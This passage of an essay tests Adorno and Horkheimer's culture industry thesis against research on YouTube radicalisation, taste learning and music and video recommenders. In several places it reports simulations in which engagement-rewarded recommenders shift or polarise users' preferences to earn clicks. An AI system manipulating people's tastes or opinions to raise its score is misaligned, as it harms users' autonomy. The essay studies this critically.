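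Munger and Phillips collected data on 26,058 videos from 35 right-wing channels and sorted the channels into three groups. Conservatives avoided explicit racism, the alt-right openly supported white nationalism, and the alt-lite stood between them and enjoyed causing offence. Viewing of the alt-right and the alt-lite rose until 2017 and fell steeply from the middle of that year, while viewing of the conservatives kept growing or levelled off. YouTube began to demote far-right videos only in January 2019, about a year and a half after the decline started. The alt-right and the alt-lite also uploaded more videos in 2017 and 2018, while viewing of their channels fell.

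Munger and Phillips favor the hypothesis that many people watched the alt-lite because it came closest to their own conservative views, and that these viewers switched to mainstream conservatives once those arrived on YouTube in large numbers. They trace the demand for more extreme videos to causes outside the platform, such as unemployment and social isolation.

Viewing fell even as uploads rose, which is good evidence against the idea that people come to want whatever producers supply, but weaker evidence about recommendations. In June 2017, as the decline began, Google's general counsel Kent Walker announced that YouTube would stop recommending inflammatory supremacist videos that did not clearly break its rules. This change may have reduced viewing of the most extreme channels well before 2019. Eight of the 54 channels Munger and Phillips first identified had also disappeared or lost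 their videos before they collected the data, and some of these may have belonged to the far right.

Manoel Horta Ribeiro (2019), responding to an early version of Munger and Phillips's paper, thought it touched on a key issue. He and his colleagues had found that many people who commented on alt-right videos had previously commented on milder channels. Munger and Phillips accept this finding but not the conclusion that it reveals a "radicalization pipeline". A viewer's comments would show the same move to a more extreme channel whether videos had changed her opinions or she had found a channel that suited the opinions she already had.

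In later work, audiences and creators influence each other. Munger (2024), in *The YouTube Apparatus*, argues that "demand creates its own supply" because YouTube shows creators how many views, likes and comments each video gets, and they adapt to these figures. He attributes radicalisation to audiences and creators "radicalizing each other", and calls YouTubers creations of their audiences.

This is close to the circle that Adorno and Horkheimer described, in which film companies gained power by following the box office. It is much faster, since creators can respond to viewing figures within days. In Munger's version, however, no producer is in control, and creators who ignore what their audience wants may lose that audience. Adorno and Horkheimer could answer that they had never put individual producers in control either, and that YouTube still decides which responses creators get to see.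 Once wants and supply keep changing each other, who could change the circle matters more than which came first, and YouTube can change it more easily than any viewer or creator.

### Tastes that people have yet to discover

People can also have tastes of their own without knowing what they are. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model a consumer whose true tastes never change. Each thing she consumes has several features, and her enjoyment is a baseline plus the value of each feature to her, with random variation. She notices only her total enjoyment and has to estimate the value of each feature from everything she has consumed.

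Suppose a listener has heard many songs with a standard chorus and a famous singer. The singer is worth 4 to her and the standard chorus 1, but she believes the reverse. Whenever she hears another song with both, she expects a total of 5 and on average gets 5, so she has no reason to change her mind. She would learn more from hearing the singer in a song without the standard chorus, because she would expect 1 and get 4.

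Della Lena and colleagues prove that combinations of this kind stop people from learning their own tastes, because the errors cancel out, and that people learn best by experiencing one feature at a time. A company that doesn't know anyone's tastes can slow learning most effectively by repeatedly offering combinations of things that are already popular and that people usually consume together. Breaking up the usual combinations speeds learning up. But a company may not gain from its customers' mistakes, which in the model can reduce profits as well as consumers' welfare.

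The model supports the opposing view in one respect, since the listener's tastes exist before anyone supplies anything. But it also shows how a narrow supply could sustain demand that doesn't match those tastes, even when sales figures are accurate. Adorno and Horkheimer could accept this account of why standard songs stay popular, but they would add that years of hearing such songs change the listener's tastes. If she has only misjudged her tastes, a few well-chosen unusual songs should correct her, whereas if the industry has changed them, she may hear the same songs and still prefer the standard ones. Stigler and Becker would also predict slow progress, because she would first have to learn how to listen to the unusual songs. Only a quick change of mind would therefore clearly favour the idea of undiscovered tastes.

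### Users who ignore recommendations

*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) examines whether people can protect their existing opinions. It models a user who becomes less likely to click on recommendations when she notices that her opinion has drifted too far from where it started.

For example, suppose that opinions lie on a scale from −1 to 1, and that a user starts at 0 and always gets recommendations at 1. After each click, her new opinion is a mixture of 50% her original opinion, 20% her latest one and 30% the recommendation. If she always clicks, her opinion settles at 0.375, and if she stops clicking it returns to 0. Now suppose that she halves her probability of clicking every time her opinion reaches 0.2 or more. Every click takes her past 0.2, so after ten clicks the probability is below 0.1%. The recommender then has almost no direct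 influence on her, but it also gets almost no clicks from her, and she has given up whatever she enjoyed about the content. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh show that she is better off this way only if she cares enough about preserving her opinion.

The full model also includes influence from other people. Friends who keep clicking on recommendations will pass on some of what they absorb, so a user's preferences can drift even if she ignores every recommendation herself.

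Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated users had no such defence, so the model does show a limit on what a recommender can do to an alert user. But it assumes that she remembers her original opinion, can measure her distance from it, and is constantly pulled back towards it. These assumptions are plausible for someone who has held firm political views for years and joins a new video service. Adorno thought that musical training began with nursery rhymes, and a listener trained from that age would have no earlier taste to compare with her present one.

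## The charge that the culture industry thesis was only asserted

Critics have asked how Adorno knew that the culture industry had shaped its listeners' tastes. Some object that he and Horkheimer never showed how the industry's effects keep the industry going. Others say that the two men had little evidence about audiences, and that Adorno distrusted the methods that might have supplied more.

### Explaining something by its effects

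A functional explanation explains something by its effect. For instance, giraffes have long necks because long necks help them reach high leaves. A giraffe needs the neck before it can reach the leaves, but natural selection explains how this benefit can account for the neck. Earlier giraffes with longer necks ate better and left more offspring, who inherited the necks.

Marxists have often explained institutions in this way. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist sympathetic to Marxism, complains in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) that they seem to assume every institution in a capitalist society serves capitalism and persists because it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Methodological Individualism*, he set off a debate among analytical Marxists in the 1980s about whether social science must explain events through the actions of individuals. In a 1982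 article, *Marxism, Functionalism, and Game Theory*, he argued that without firm knowledge of mechanisms at the individual level, the grand Marxist claims would remain speculation.

It is easy to mistake an ordinary causal claim for a functional explanation. In *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9*, Williams (2004) and other students in a graduate seminar discussed Elster's article, and one of them cited a study finding that children who eat breakfast do better at school. Their teacher pointed out that this describes only an effect of breakfast. It would become a functional explanation if doing well at school somehow caused the children to keep eating breakfast.

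Elster states the requirements more exactly. Let X be an institution or a pattern of behaviour, Y one of its effects, and Z a group of people. Y explains X only if:

1. X causes Y.
2. Y benefits Z.
3. The people who produce X do not intend Y.
4. The people in Z do not recognise Y, or at least do not recognise that X causes it.
5. Y keeps X going, by a causal loop that passes through Z.

He thinks most functional explanations in social science fail at the last step, because their authors assume the loop exists. He accepts some functional explanations of how firms behave. Competition can ruin firms whose habits lose money, even if no manager knows which habits matter, and the profitable habits then survive because of their effects.

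The third and fourth conditions exclude deliberate policy. If a studio makes a certain kind of film to create a taste for it, the studio's expectation of that effect explains the film, and no loop is needed. But noticing a loop doesn't necessarily break it. The political scientist Morris Fiorina argued that American bureaucracy grew partly because it helped members of Congress win re-election. Voters who had trouble with a government office asked their representative for help, and the grateful ones voted for her. Representatives who spent their time helping these voters kept their seats and left more decisions to the offices, which led to more complaints. If representatives later noticed the pattern and exploited it, the bureaucracy would still grow.

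### Knowing why before knowing how

G. A. Cohen, a philosopher who defended Marx's theory of history, thought that Elster asked for too much too soon. In a 1980 letter to The New York Review of Books, Cohen pointed out that people explained the useful features of animals by their usefulness before Darwin discovered the mechanism that vindicated those explanations. Cohen accepted that Marx, unlike Darwin, described no mechanism, but he regarded this as a gap in the theory, not proof that it was unscientific.

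Peter Singer, who had reviewed Cohen's book, replied that Darwin made talk of functions unnecessary, because a biologist needs to know only how differences in neck length affected the survival and reproduction of earlier giraffes. This describes modern biology fairly, but it doesn't answer Cohen's point about the years before Darwin. Someone who believed at that time that giraffes had long necks because of the leaves was right, and may have had good reasons.

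Those reasons would have to come from comparisons. Williams and the other students discuss Cohen's 1982 reply to Elster, in which he recommends looking for "appropriately consonant and discrepant parallel instances". For the culture industry, this would mean comparing commercial radio with a public broadcaster that is funded by a licence fee and gains little from a steady demand for standard songs. If both played equally standard songs, commercial advantage would be a poor explanation of why the songs are standard. If only the commercial station did, the explanation would gain some support, although a third factor could still be responsible, just as the family's social class turned out to matter in the breakfast study.

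Adorno and Horkheimer mention one comparison of this kind. They write that in Germany before the Nazis, the state and other patrons had protected universities, theatres, orchestras and museums from the market, which gave some artists the strength to resist supply and demand. They do not ask whether people who attended those theatres had different tastes from similar people elsewhere. Cohen's defence therefore lets them leave the mechanism for later, but it requires other evidence, of which they collected only fragments.

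### The conditions applied

For film, X is the production of standard films, Y is a taste for them, and Z is the film companies. For a recommender trained on engagement, X is the way the system selects items, Y is a change in users' tastes that raises engagement, and Z is the company that runs the service.

| Condition | Box office | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | Adorno and Horkheimer describe how this could happen but measure no audience. | Programmers write this effect into their simulations. |
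| Y benefits Z | A steady taste brings steady receipts. | Engagement is the reward, and usually brings in money too. |
| Nobody intends Y | The chapter leaves this open. | This holds where designers ask only for engagement. |
| Z does not recognise Y | This fits producers who treat the public's taste as given. | This fails where engineers know the research on preference shift. |
| Y keeps X going | Studios plan new films from receipts. | Retraining favours whatever earned engagement. |

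The culture industry thesis does best on the last condition, where Elster expected explanations to fail. Studios counted tickets and planned their next films accordingly. The loop also passes through identifiable people, as Elster required, since somebody at the studio read the figures and somebody approved the scripts. The seminar's teacher remarked that Elster was willing to assume that an institution has the effect in question, and worried about how the effect acts back on the institution. With film, the studio's response to the public's taste is clear enough, but Adorno and Horkheimer assume that the studio formed that taste.

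A recommender has a tighter feedback loop than a film studio. A studio executive can misread receipts or ignore them, whereas retraining changes the recommender automatically and can use a separate record for each user. The recommender behaves as it does because of the results similar behaviour produced in the past, so it is an unusually clear case of explanation by effects. But the loop works equally well if users click more because the system has learned what they already liked, and outside a simulation nobody can switch off its influence on taste to check.

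Box-office figures can explain why a studio that has made both Westerns and musicals makes more Westerns, but not why it has never tried a third kind of film. Adorno and Horkheimer attribute this to the companies' fear of risk, which is a reasonable explanation but not a functional one.

### How much influence the circle needs

Elster's conditions require an effect without specifying its size, and for film the size matters a great deal. Suppose that 40% of an audience's demand would be for standard films if the studios had no influence on it. Suppose also that each year's demand is a mixture of this original taste and the previous year's supply, with b as the weight of supply:

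demand next year = (1 − b) × 40% + b × this year's share of standard films

Supply has no effect on taste if b is 0, and the original taste has no effect if b is 1, as in the strong reading of the thesis.

Studios that simply matched demand would not sustain the circle, even with considerable influence. If b is 0.5 and 90% of this year's films are standard, demand for standard films falls to 65% next year, then to 52.5% and about 46%, and continues towards the original 40%, because the influence only delays the return.

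The result changes if studios are cautious and make only the kind of film that more than half the audience wants. They begin with only standard films, and demand for these settles at 70%, so the studios never have a reason to stop. This happens only if b is greater than one sixth. With less influence, demand for standard films falls below half, and studios that knew this would switch.

But they might not know it, since receipts for standard films do not show whether audiences wanted anything else. Ignorance alone could then keep standard films in production indefinitely with b at 0.

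The recommender resembles the cautious studio because it puts the items with the highest predicted engagement at the top of the screen and leaves out most of the rest. It can also learn about neglected tastes by occasionally showing something else. A small influence from either one may be enough to sustain a taste that would otherwise have faded, so critics can't dismiss the thesis by showing that the influence is modest. Defenders still need evidence that it is large enough, and nobody had measured it in 1944.

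### Who gains from a docile audience

Adorno and Horkheimer also make a larger claim, that entertainment helps keep the whole economic order in place. They say people seek amusement to escape mechanised work and to recover the strength to face it again. Here Y is the audience's willingness to go on working and obeying. The loop is much harder to find in this case, because avoiding a strike at a factory doesn't raise a studio's ticket sales.

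Suppose a film that praises obedience loses its studio $50,000 in ticket sales but saves a thousand employers a total of $1 million in strike losses. The studio is one of those employers, so its share of the savings is about $1,000. It would lose money by making the film, although employers as a group would gain. Elster recommended game theory to Marxists because of problems like this one, where an outcome serves a class but no member of the class has a reason to produce it.

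Companies can solve the problem by agreeing on common rules. From 1934 the major Hollywood studios enforced a Production Code, which forbade films from ridiculing the law or creating sympathy for breaking it. But the studios adopted the code deliberately, largely under pressure from religious groups, so a historian would explain it by people's intentions. Adorno and Horkheimer also observe that film companies depended on banks and that the most powerful broadcaster depended on the electrical industry. A banker might have used this dependence to favour films that encouraged obedience, but Adorno and Horkheimer describe no case of this.

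Michael Rosen, a British philosopher, makes this charge against the Frankfurt School and the wider Marxist tradition in *On Voluntary Servitude* (1996). He asks why anyone should believe that societies tend to maintain themselves, and how a society could bring about the beliefs it needs. Noticing that a belief is convenient for the powerful does not explain why people hold it. In Rosen's view, critical theorists adopted Hegel's idea that society is a whole that shapes its parts after abandoning his reasons for it.

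Rosen also has a rival explanation. People may put up with an unjust order because each of them would risk a great deal and achieve very little by resisting alone. Likewise, a listener can find the songs on the radio dull but leave the radio on because she can't change the programme by herself. This accounts for Adorno's consumers who see through what they buy, and it doesn't assume that the industry formed their wishes. It doesn't explain as well why some listeners were so fond of the songs.

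Axel Honneth, who later directed the Institute for Social Research, found a different gap in *The Critique of Power* (1985). He argues that Adorno and Horkheimer describe powerful organisations acting directly on the minds of isolated individuals, and leave out the families, workplaces and neighbourhoods in which people talk about what they have seen and decide what to make of it. He says they also infer the effects of film from its technique, as if the audience contributed nothing.

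If a woman's colleagues make fun of a film over lunch, the film may affect her less than if she had only watched it. Colleagues can also increase the influence, as when everyone at the factory is humming the same tune. Honneth's objection therefore means that the influence can't be calculated from the film alone, though it doesn't show that the influence is small. Adorno needed to study the audience, and in 1938 he had taken a job where he could have done so.

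### A machine for likes and dislikes

The job was on Paul Lazarsfeld's Princeton Radio Research Project, which the Rockefeller Foundation funded. Lazarsfeld, an emigrant from Austria, and Frank Stanton, a researcher at the broadcaster CBS, had developed a machine called the program analyzer. Listeners pressed a green button when they liked what they heard, a red one when they disliked it, and neither when they were indifferent. The machine recorded the presses on a moving strip of paper, so researchers could match them to the programme and ask listeners about particular moments.

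Lazarsfeld hoped that Adorno would bring European theory to this kind of research. Adorno's 1969 memoir, *Scientific Experiences of a European Scholar in America*, instead describes a disagreement with his colleagues, who treated listeners' reactions as the basic source of knowledge. He thought researchers first had to find out how far the reactions were spontaneous, and how far they resulted from plugging and from the listeners' place in society. When the project asked him to "measure culture", it occurred to him that culture might be the condition that excludes any mentality able to measure it.

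Adorno also worried that the method was circular. He wanted to study how music had become something companies count and sell, and using the machine meant studying this by counting. Listeners without musical training found it hard to put their experience into words, so interviews could not easily supply what the buttons left out. The terms of the grant also confined research to the existing commercial radio system, though Adorno admits that he did not strictly keep to them.

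The remark about culture is more of an aphorism than an argument, but his doubt about reactions is sound. Suppose a listener presses the green button at the start of every chorus. The strip of paper records when she was pleased, but it would look the same whether she had always liked such choruses or had learned to like them from the radio. Even a million strips would not show which was true.

This is a reason to design a different study rather than give up on measurement. Researchers could have used the same machine to record listeners' reactions before and after a month of unusual songs, and compared them with the reactions of a group that heard the usual ones. Broadcasters accidentally created similar conditions in 1941, when a dispute over fees led the main American networks to keep songs by members of ASCAP, the largest songwriters' society, off the air for about ten months. Stations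 played old, out-of-copyright tunes and songs from new publishers instead. A researcher with a program analyzer could have tested whether listeners grew fond of these substitutes.

Adorno thought such research was possible. In the memoir he calls it an open question how far listeners take in the social meaning he found in the music, and says that only empirical work can answer it. He thought it naive to assume either that what listeners take in matches that meaning or that the two are unrelated. But the foundation stopped funding the music study around 1940, before anyone had turned his theory into workable experiments, and he published his account of the listener without them.

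### Whether anything could count against it

In the same memoir Adorno discusses *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950), a large study of prejudice on which he later worked with psychologists in California. He says the group never regarded its theory as merely a set of hypotheses. It derived questions from the theory and judged the answers on their merits, but did not intend the findings to prove or disprove the theory. A researcher who treats the culture industry in this way can learn a great deal about audiences without testing the central claim.

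Elster describes a habit that protects Marxist explanations in particular. If a government acts against the interests of capitalists, the theorist replies that it is serving their long-run interests. Elster calls this "heads I win, tails you lose". In his 1982 article he adds that a theorist can also change the beneficiary. A policy may serve the individual capitalist, the capitalist class at his expense, or the whole system at the expense of both. With enough time scales and beneficiaries to choose from, a theorist can argue that any policy serves capitalism.

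Adorno and Horkheimer sometimes explain away apparent counterexamples, as when they treat a studio's losses on an unpopular star as an expense the system can afford. Orson Welles broke the rules of Hollywood film-making, which might seem to count against their claim that the industry excludes everything different. They reply that the industry forgives Welles because his departures are calculated and confirm the rules. If conventional and unconventional films both confirm the system, no film could be evidence against the claim.

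These passages protect the strong reading, on which nothing escapes the system, but the weak reading is easier to refute. It would be wrong if careful studies repeatedly found that listeners' tastes stayed the same after a station changed its programmes, or that people who had heard less commercial music were just as attached to its conventions. Adorno's objection to the program analyzer doesn't apply to these studies, because they compare reactions under different conditions instead of taking them as given.

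Listeners' mockery is a harder case. Adorno could interpret it as revenge on music that people had been forced to like, but a skeptic could take the same laughter as proof that the industry had failed to control them. To decide between these interpretations, a researcher would need to know beforehand which reactions each side expected. The Institute for Social Research ran a study in the 1960s that came close to this.

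### The royal wedding

The study examined how Germans reacted to the wedding of Princess Beatrix and Claus von Amsberg. Adorno explains in "Free Time" that the researchers expected people to take the event seriously because they thought people would show "personalisation". This is a tendency to overrate famous individuals and private relationships to compensate for a society that treats people according to their functions. The interviewers asked for people's immediate reactions, but also asked control questions about the event's political significance.

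The study would have confirmed the theory if it had not included the control questions, which brought out people's realism. Adorno calls the study a textbook example of how empirical research can inform and correct critical theory, which is striking because he had objected to Lazarsfeld's machine.

He cautiously concludes that people consume what the industry offers them with some reservation, much as even a naive theatregoer doesn't take the events on stage for real. He even suggests that they don't quite believe in it. He thinks their real interests are still strong enough to resist, within limits, and he sees a chance of *Mündigkeit*, the maturity of people who think for themselves.

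Critics are right to quote "Free Time" against the idea of total control, but its concession concerns only what people believe. The interviewees still enjoyed the wedding as much as the researchers had predicted. Someone can think a royal wedding politically trivial and still want to watch the next one, perhaps because the magazines have given her the habit. The study did not examine whether supply creates demand in this way.

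Adorno also fits the surprising result into his theory, saying it agrees with the prediction that a society whose contradictions persist cannot fully integrate people, even in their consciousness. If the interviewees had taken the wedding seriously, he could have reported that the integration was succeeding. Either result would have fit the theory, a problem Elster would recognise. In Adorno's favour, he had recorded his expectation and told his readers that it turned out to be wrong.

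In "Transparencies on Film", Adorno asks researchers to prioritize studying the gap between a film's intended and actual effects. He also writes that people's consciousness secretly wishes to change on its own, and that the industry prevents this. The proposal is good, but the claim is almost impossible to check with an ordinary survey because it predicts that people will stay as they are, which they might do without the industry.

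### Exaggeration on purpose

Some defenders reply that critics have misread a book that exaggerates deliberately. In their chapter on the Marquis de Sade, Adorno and Horkheimer write that "only exaggeration is true". They argue in the preface that every available form of expression has tended to adapt to prevailing ways of thinking. If so, a measured description of the film industry would probably repeat the industry's view of itself, and a writer would have to exaggerate to make readers notice anything else.

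Plamen Andreev develops this defence in the Berlin Journal of Critical Theory's *Dialectic of Enlightenment at 80* (2025). He argues that for Adorno all thinking exaggerates, because a real thought goes beyond what the given facts confirm. He denies that the exaggerations are rhetorical decoration or warnings about an avoidable future. His example is classical economics, which explained the value of goods by the labour that went into them. The economists had the facts right, but they never asked why labour should take the form of value, and so took for granted the historical arrangement that produced those facts.

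The culture industry chapter does something similar with box-office receipts. A studio correctly reports that people bought tickets, and Adorno and Horkheimer ask how the public came to want such films. Facts about sales can't answer that question, so they were justified in going beyond those facts. But they could have asked it without making the exaggerated claim that all mass culture is identical.

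Andreev also answers this. He thinks capitalist society is a totality, in that its economic laws rule over people like laws of nature. But he thinks it also isn't one, because those laws exist only through what people do. Extreme language is supposed to express both sides. He accepts that such language can be mistaken, and finds the empirical "proof" of many of the book's claims in the historical catastrophe its authors lived through.

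Fascism and the war showed that an advanced society can turn on its own members, and they explain why Horkheimer and Adorno, both refugees, wrote as they did. But they are not evidence that a publisher can make people want thirty-two-bar songs. The United States did not become fascist, even though it had the most powerful film industry in the world.

Honneth, who had criticised the book in 1985, later offered another defence of it. He suggested reading it as a "disclosing" critique, which uses striking images and overstatement to make familiar things look strange, so that readers see their own society differently. The phrase "culture industry" does this by joining two words that educated Germans kept apart. Fabian Freyenhagen, who introduces the issue of the Berlin Journal of Critical Theory, thinks Honneth left this kind of critique unable to stand on its own, and credits another contributor,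 Henry Pickford, with showing that it can.

A disclosing critique succeeds if a reader leaves the cinema and wonders for the first time why she wanted to see the film. Elster's conditions don't apply to it, since it isn't meant as an explanation. But it could succeed even if the studio had no influence on her taste, so its success can't support the causal claim. Freyenhagen also holds that nobody should separate the book's content from its form. If he is right, a critic who extracts a testable hypothesis from the chapter has misread it, and so has an admirer who extracts a prediction about recommenders.

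An author can exaggerate and still explain causes, as long as they keep track of the exaggeration. The sociologist Max Weber recommended "ideal types", deliberately one-sided pictures of institutions, so that researchers could measure how far real cases differ from them. Programmers do the same with numbers. A reader who thinks that Kasirzadeh and Evans greatly overestimated how much each opposing post polarises a partisan can replace their figure of 1% to 10% with 0.1%. The system then loses about three clicks by showing ten opposing posts and gains less than a tenth of a click over the next twenty recommendations, so it no longer benefits from polarising the user. Adorno and Horkheimer's claim that all mass culture is identical contains no figure that a doubtful reader could lower.

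## The claim that the thesis foresaw recommender problems

Several philosophers and media scholars have recently used Adorno and Horkheimer's 1944 chapter on the culture industry to explain music services that send every listener a different playlist each Monday. Some of them hold that the chapter foresaw what recommenders do to people. Yet these services look like a clear counterexample to Adorno and Horkheimer's claim that all mass culture is identical under monopoly.

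### What the chapter's defenders say

Reeves and Sinnicks (2023), in *Totally Administered Heteronomy*, make the broadest claim, that later technology has made Adorno's views on work, leisure and politics more plausible than they seemed in his lifetime. They concede that he could not have anticipated particular inventions, but call his predictions of the general direction "strikingly prescient".

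Reeves and Sinnicks's main example on leisure is video streaming, which offers an almost endless supply of the distraction that Adorno thought tired workers needed. They argue that autoplay, which by default starts the next episode as soon as the credits roll, removes the moment when a viewer would have decided whether to carry on.

Adorno and Horkheimer complained that sound film moved too fast for viewers to reflect, and a similar complaint applies to autoplay. But autoplay needs no learning algorithm and can work the same way for everyone. A viewer may also watch a fourth episode only because nothing interrupted her, without having come to want it. Autoplay supports Adorno's account of tired consumers better than it supports the idea of manufactured demand.

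Expósito Reyes (2023), in *Dialéctica de la Ilustración en tiempo de la razón algorítmica*, describes how Spotify's recommender records which songs a listener plays, skips, repeats and saves, and estimates how attached she is to each artist. This information goes into a "taste profile", which also covers how varied and mainstream her listening is, how much of it is older music, and how willing she is to hear something unfamiliar.

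Spotify uses a listener's profile to help compile Discover Weekly, a list of thirty songs she has not yet played on the service. It looks for playlists containing songs she likes, picks out the songs that are new to her, and keeps those that match her profile. It gives more weight to playlists with many followers and to its own. Expósito Reyes concludes that the list's individuality is partly an illusion, because other listeners' tastes determine much of what goes into it.

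Expósito Reyes also suggests that a listener may gradually come to match her profile, because the service addresses her only through it. Krueger and colleagues would call this concept shift, since a change in the listener would have made the prediction accurate. Of the readings of the chapter discussed here, this one comes closest to the machine-learning claim, but Expósito Reyes has no listening data to support it.

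Mao (2026), in *論演算法時代的文化工業* ("The Culture Industry in the Algorithmic Age"), defends the thesis by revising it. Mao accepts that companies no longer control people mainly by supplying the same content repeatedly, and argues that the control now lies in how services shape attention and memory. Mao draws on the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who held that recordings change how people experience time. A film takes its whole audience through the same sequence at the same speed, whereas a short-video feed records how long each person watches and adjusts what comes next, so everyone follows a different sequence.

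This is a reasonable revision, but it gives up the uniformity that Adorno and Horkheimer considered essential. Since the thesis needs this much change to cover personalized feeds, it did not predict them.

Mao also claims that platforms amplify and harden the interests they detect, citing an audit of TikTok by Fabian Baumann and colleagues (2025). The researchers ran automated accounts with assigned interests and found that TikTok strongly increased the share of matching videos, typically within the first 200 videos, and that variety gradually declined. But the researchers chose the bots' interests, so the audit can't show that people's tastes narrow along with their feeds.

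Other readers draw the connection differently. *Un avenir commun au sein de la société numérique* treats the reversal of the producers' justification as a crucial point of the chapter. Eurozine's *100 billion rows per second* calls the analysis of users' data a new stage of the culture industry, and notes that in the 1940s people's dealings with one another were not yet directly part of it. Berry (2025), in *Synthetic media and computational capitalism*, builds a critical theory of AI without claiming that the chapter foresaw it. Berry mentions Horkheimer and Adorno's pseudo-individuation only in a footnote, to distinguish it from a newer kind of estrangement built into technical systems.

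### The accounts side by side

| Part | Culture industry | Recommender | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply changes wants | Retroactive need | Concept shift | Close, on causes |
| Behaviour guides supply | The "vote" at the box office | Engagement as reward and training data | Close |
| Sorting people | Types based on income and price range | A profile of each user, which changes with use | Loose |
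| Source of the problem | The role of technology in the economy | Objective, time horizon and training method | Poor |
| Expected result | Sameness and agreement | Whatever raises the score | Poor |

Retroactive need is a claim about both causes and excuses, while concept shift covers only causes. Any excuses come from a learning algorithm's owners, who may be making one when they present watch time as proof of satisfaction. But the machine-learning papers provide a way to calculate when changing people is advantageous, which Adorno and Horkheimer never attempted.

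The comparison between votes and engagement is good except in whose votes are counted together. Box-office receipts combine the whole public's choices into one total. Suppose that 70 of a town's 100 listeners prefer standard songs and 30 prefer something odder. A radio station with a single frequency attracts the most listeners by playing standard songs all day. A recommender can give each group what it likes, and loses clicks if it treats the 30 like the 70. Because it counts each listener's votes separately, the majority's taste need not crowd out everyone else's. In both systems, though, nobody can vote for a song that never appears.

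The sorting of consumers that Adorno and Horkheimer describe matches recommender systems less closely than it seems to. The companies in their account drew up income groups in advance, whereas a taste profile starts from what a person did and changes when she does something else. If a father plays lullabies to a sick child for a week, his profile may be wrong for a while, but his later listening can correct it.

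Still, the service decides which differences between people it records. Spotify can note that someone plays mostly older music, but it has no direct record of whether she listened closely or left the room. It also uses the profile to decide what she hears, so a wrong guess can produce some of the evidence that seems to confirm it. The chapter's income groups could have had the same effect on a much larger scale, if people got used to the magazines publishers intended for them.

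### Blaming the economy or the algorithm

Adorno and Horkheimer attribute the sameness of films and broadcasts to what technology does in the economy of their time, rather than to "a law of movement in technology as such." Krueger and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh and Evans, look for the cause of recommender problems in what a system is rewarded for, how far into the future its training counts results, and how engineers train it.

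These diagnoses lead to different predictions. A public broadcaster with no advertising could train a long-horizon recommender to increase listening time. If the algorithm is the problem, this recommender would have the same incentive to change its listeners as a commercial one, but if the economy is the problem, the broadcaster should do less harm. If a commercial service switched to a myopic learner and made sure that retraining didn't bring the incentive back, Krueger and colleagues would expect less pressure on users' tastes, while Adorno and Horkheimer would probably expect the company to find another way to get the same result.

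A defender of the chapter can combine the two diagnoses: the economy explains why a company rewards engagement, and the algorithm explains what happens next. Kasirzadeh and Evans themselves doubted that companies would adopt a reward unrelated to engagement. On this combined account, however, the 1944 thesis explains only the choice of goal. The chapter contains no counterpart to Krueger and colleagues' finding that a different method of tuning can make a learner exploit an incentive it had previously ignored, even when the goal stays the same.

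Intention differs too, though less sharply. Adorno and Horkheimer thought that the power of society forced the culture industry into its role, so their account didn't need a conspiracy. But somebody at the studio still read the receipts, formed an opinion of the public and approved a script. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated feed, nobody formed an opinion of the users or chose to polarise them.

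An algorithm can even score better just because users become more predictable. If it is scored purely on accuracy, its score would improve if an erratic user lost interest and never clicked again. A studio with empty cinemas would go bankrupt however accurately it had predicted them. Predictable demand did help studios, because they had to pay for a film before they knew whether anyone would come, but it was valuable only as a way to sell tickets.

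The expected results also differ. Adorno and Horkheimer wrote that the industry "inaugurates total harmony" by approving the public's demand for rubbish. Rewarding a learner for clicks gives it no incentive to produce harmony, and the simulated feed earned clicks by making partisans more partisan. Reeves and Sinnicks think Adorno would have found the state of online politics unsurprising, since he had warned in the 1940s about destructive tendencies in individuals, and in the 1960s about how right-wing extremists could present themselves as defenders of true democracy. But he gave those warnings in other works, where he blamed extremism on the damage society does to people and did not describe a supplier who gains when people's opinions change.

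### Identical goods and different feeds

The hardest objection to the claim that the thesis foresaw recommender problems is that Adorno and Horkheimer were describing uniformity. They complained that radio turned everyone into listeners and gave them programmes that were "all exactly the same". Today, two people who open the same video app may see no videos in common.

Adorno would answer that the differences are only pseudo-individualisation. The 1944 chapter applies the idea well beyond dance bands. Adorno and Horkheimer call the difference between Chrysler and General Motors cars basically illusory, and say the same of films from Warner Brothers and Metro Goldwyn Mayer. They add that even the expensive and cheap models of a single car firm differ less and less, in features such as the number of cylinders, engine capacity and patented gadgets. Elsewhere the chapter compares the individuality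 of people on show to Yale locks, which differ by fractions of a millimetre, though this is an awkward example because those fractions determine which key opens each lock.

Netflix's personalised artwork is a clear example of pseudo-individualisation. Netflix engineers Ashok Chandrashekar and colleagues (2017) explain in *Artwork Personalization at Netflix* how the service chooses a picture to advertise a film to each subscriber. It might advertise the same film, *Good Will Hunting*, with a picture of Matt Damon and Minnie Driver to someone who watches many romances and a picture of Robin Williams to someone who prefers comedies.

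It is harder to show that the films and series themselves are alike. *Algorithmic personalization and standardization* (2026) analyses the synopses of 31 Korean romantic comedy series on Netflix in Turkey. It finds the same themes of love, family and differences in social status, and concludes that personalised recommendations conceal standardised content. But romantic comedies are love stories by definition, so the shared theme of love does not show that the content is standardised. A fairer test would compare what different subscribers watch across the whole catalogue.

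### What studies of diversity have measured

Such comparisons exist, but "diversity" can mean several things in them. Suppose Ann and Ben each play two folk songs and two jazz songs. Each person's listening is varied, and they listen to the same mix of genres. If Ann switches to only folk and Ben to only jazz, each person's listening becomes less varied, but the difference between them increases.

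In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2018), Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt simulated users who only partly knew how much they would enjoy each item. The users tended to pick items the recommender ranked highly, and the recommender then retrained on their picks. Compared with an ideal system that knew everyone's true preferences, this loop made users' choices more alike without making them better off. Some users also lost more than others.

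The simulation by Chaney and colleagues produces the sameness that Adorno described without the manufactured wants he blamed for it, so it does not support his explanation. The users' underlying preferences never change. Their choices converge because the system learns from behaviour it has already influenced, and because users rely on its rankings.

In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), David Holtz, Ben Carterette and colleagues found a different pattern in a field experiment on podcast recommendations for about 900,000 Spotify users in seventeen countries. Some users received recommendations based on their music listening, while others received podcasts popular in their demographic group. Personalisation increased podcast streams by 28.90% on average. It reduced the diversity of individual users' listening by 11.51%, but increased diversity across users by 5.96%.

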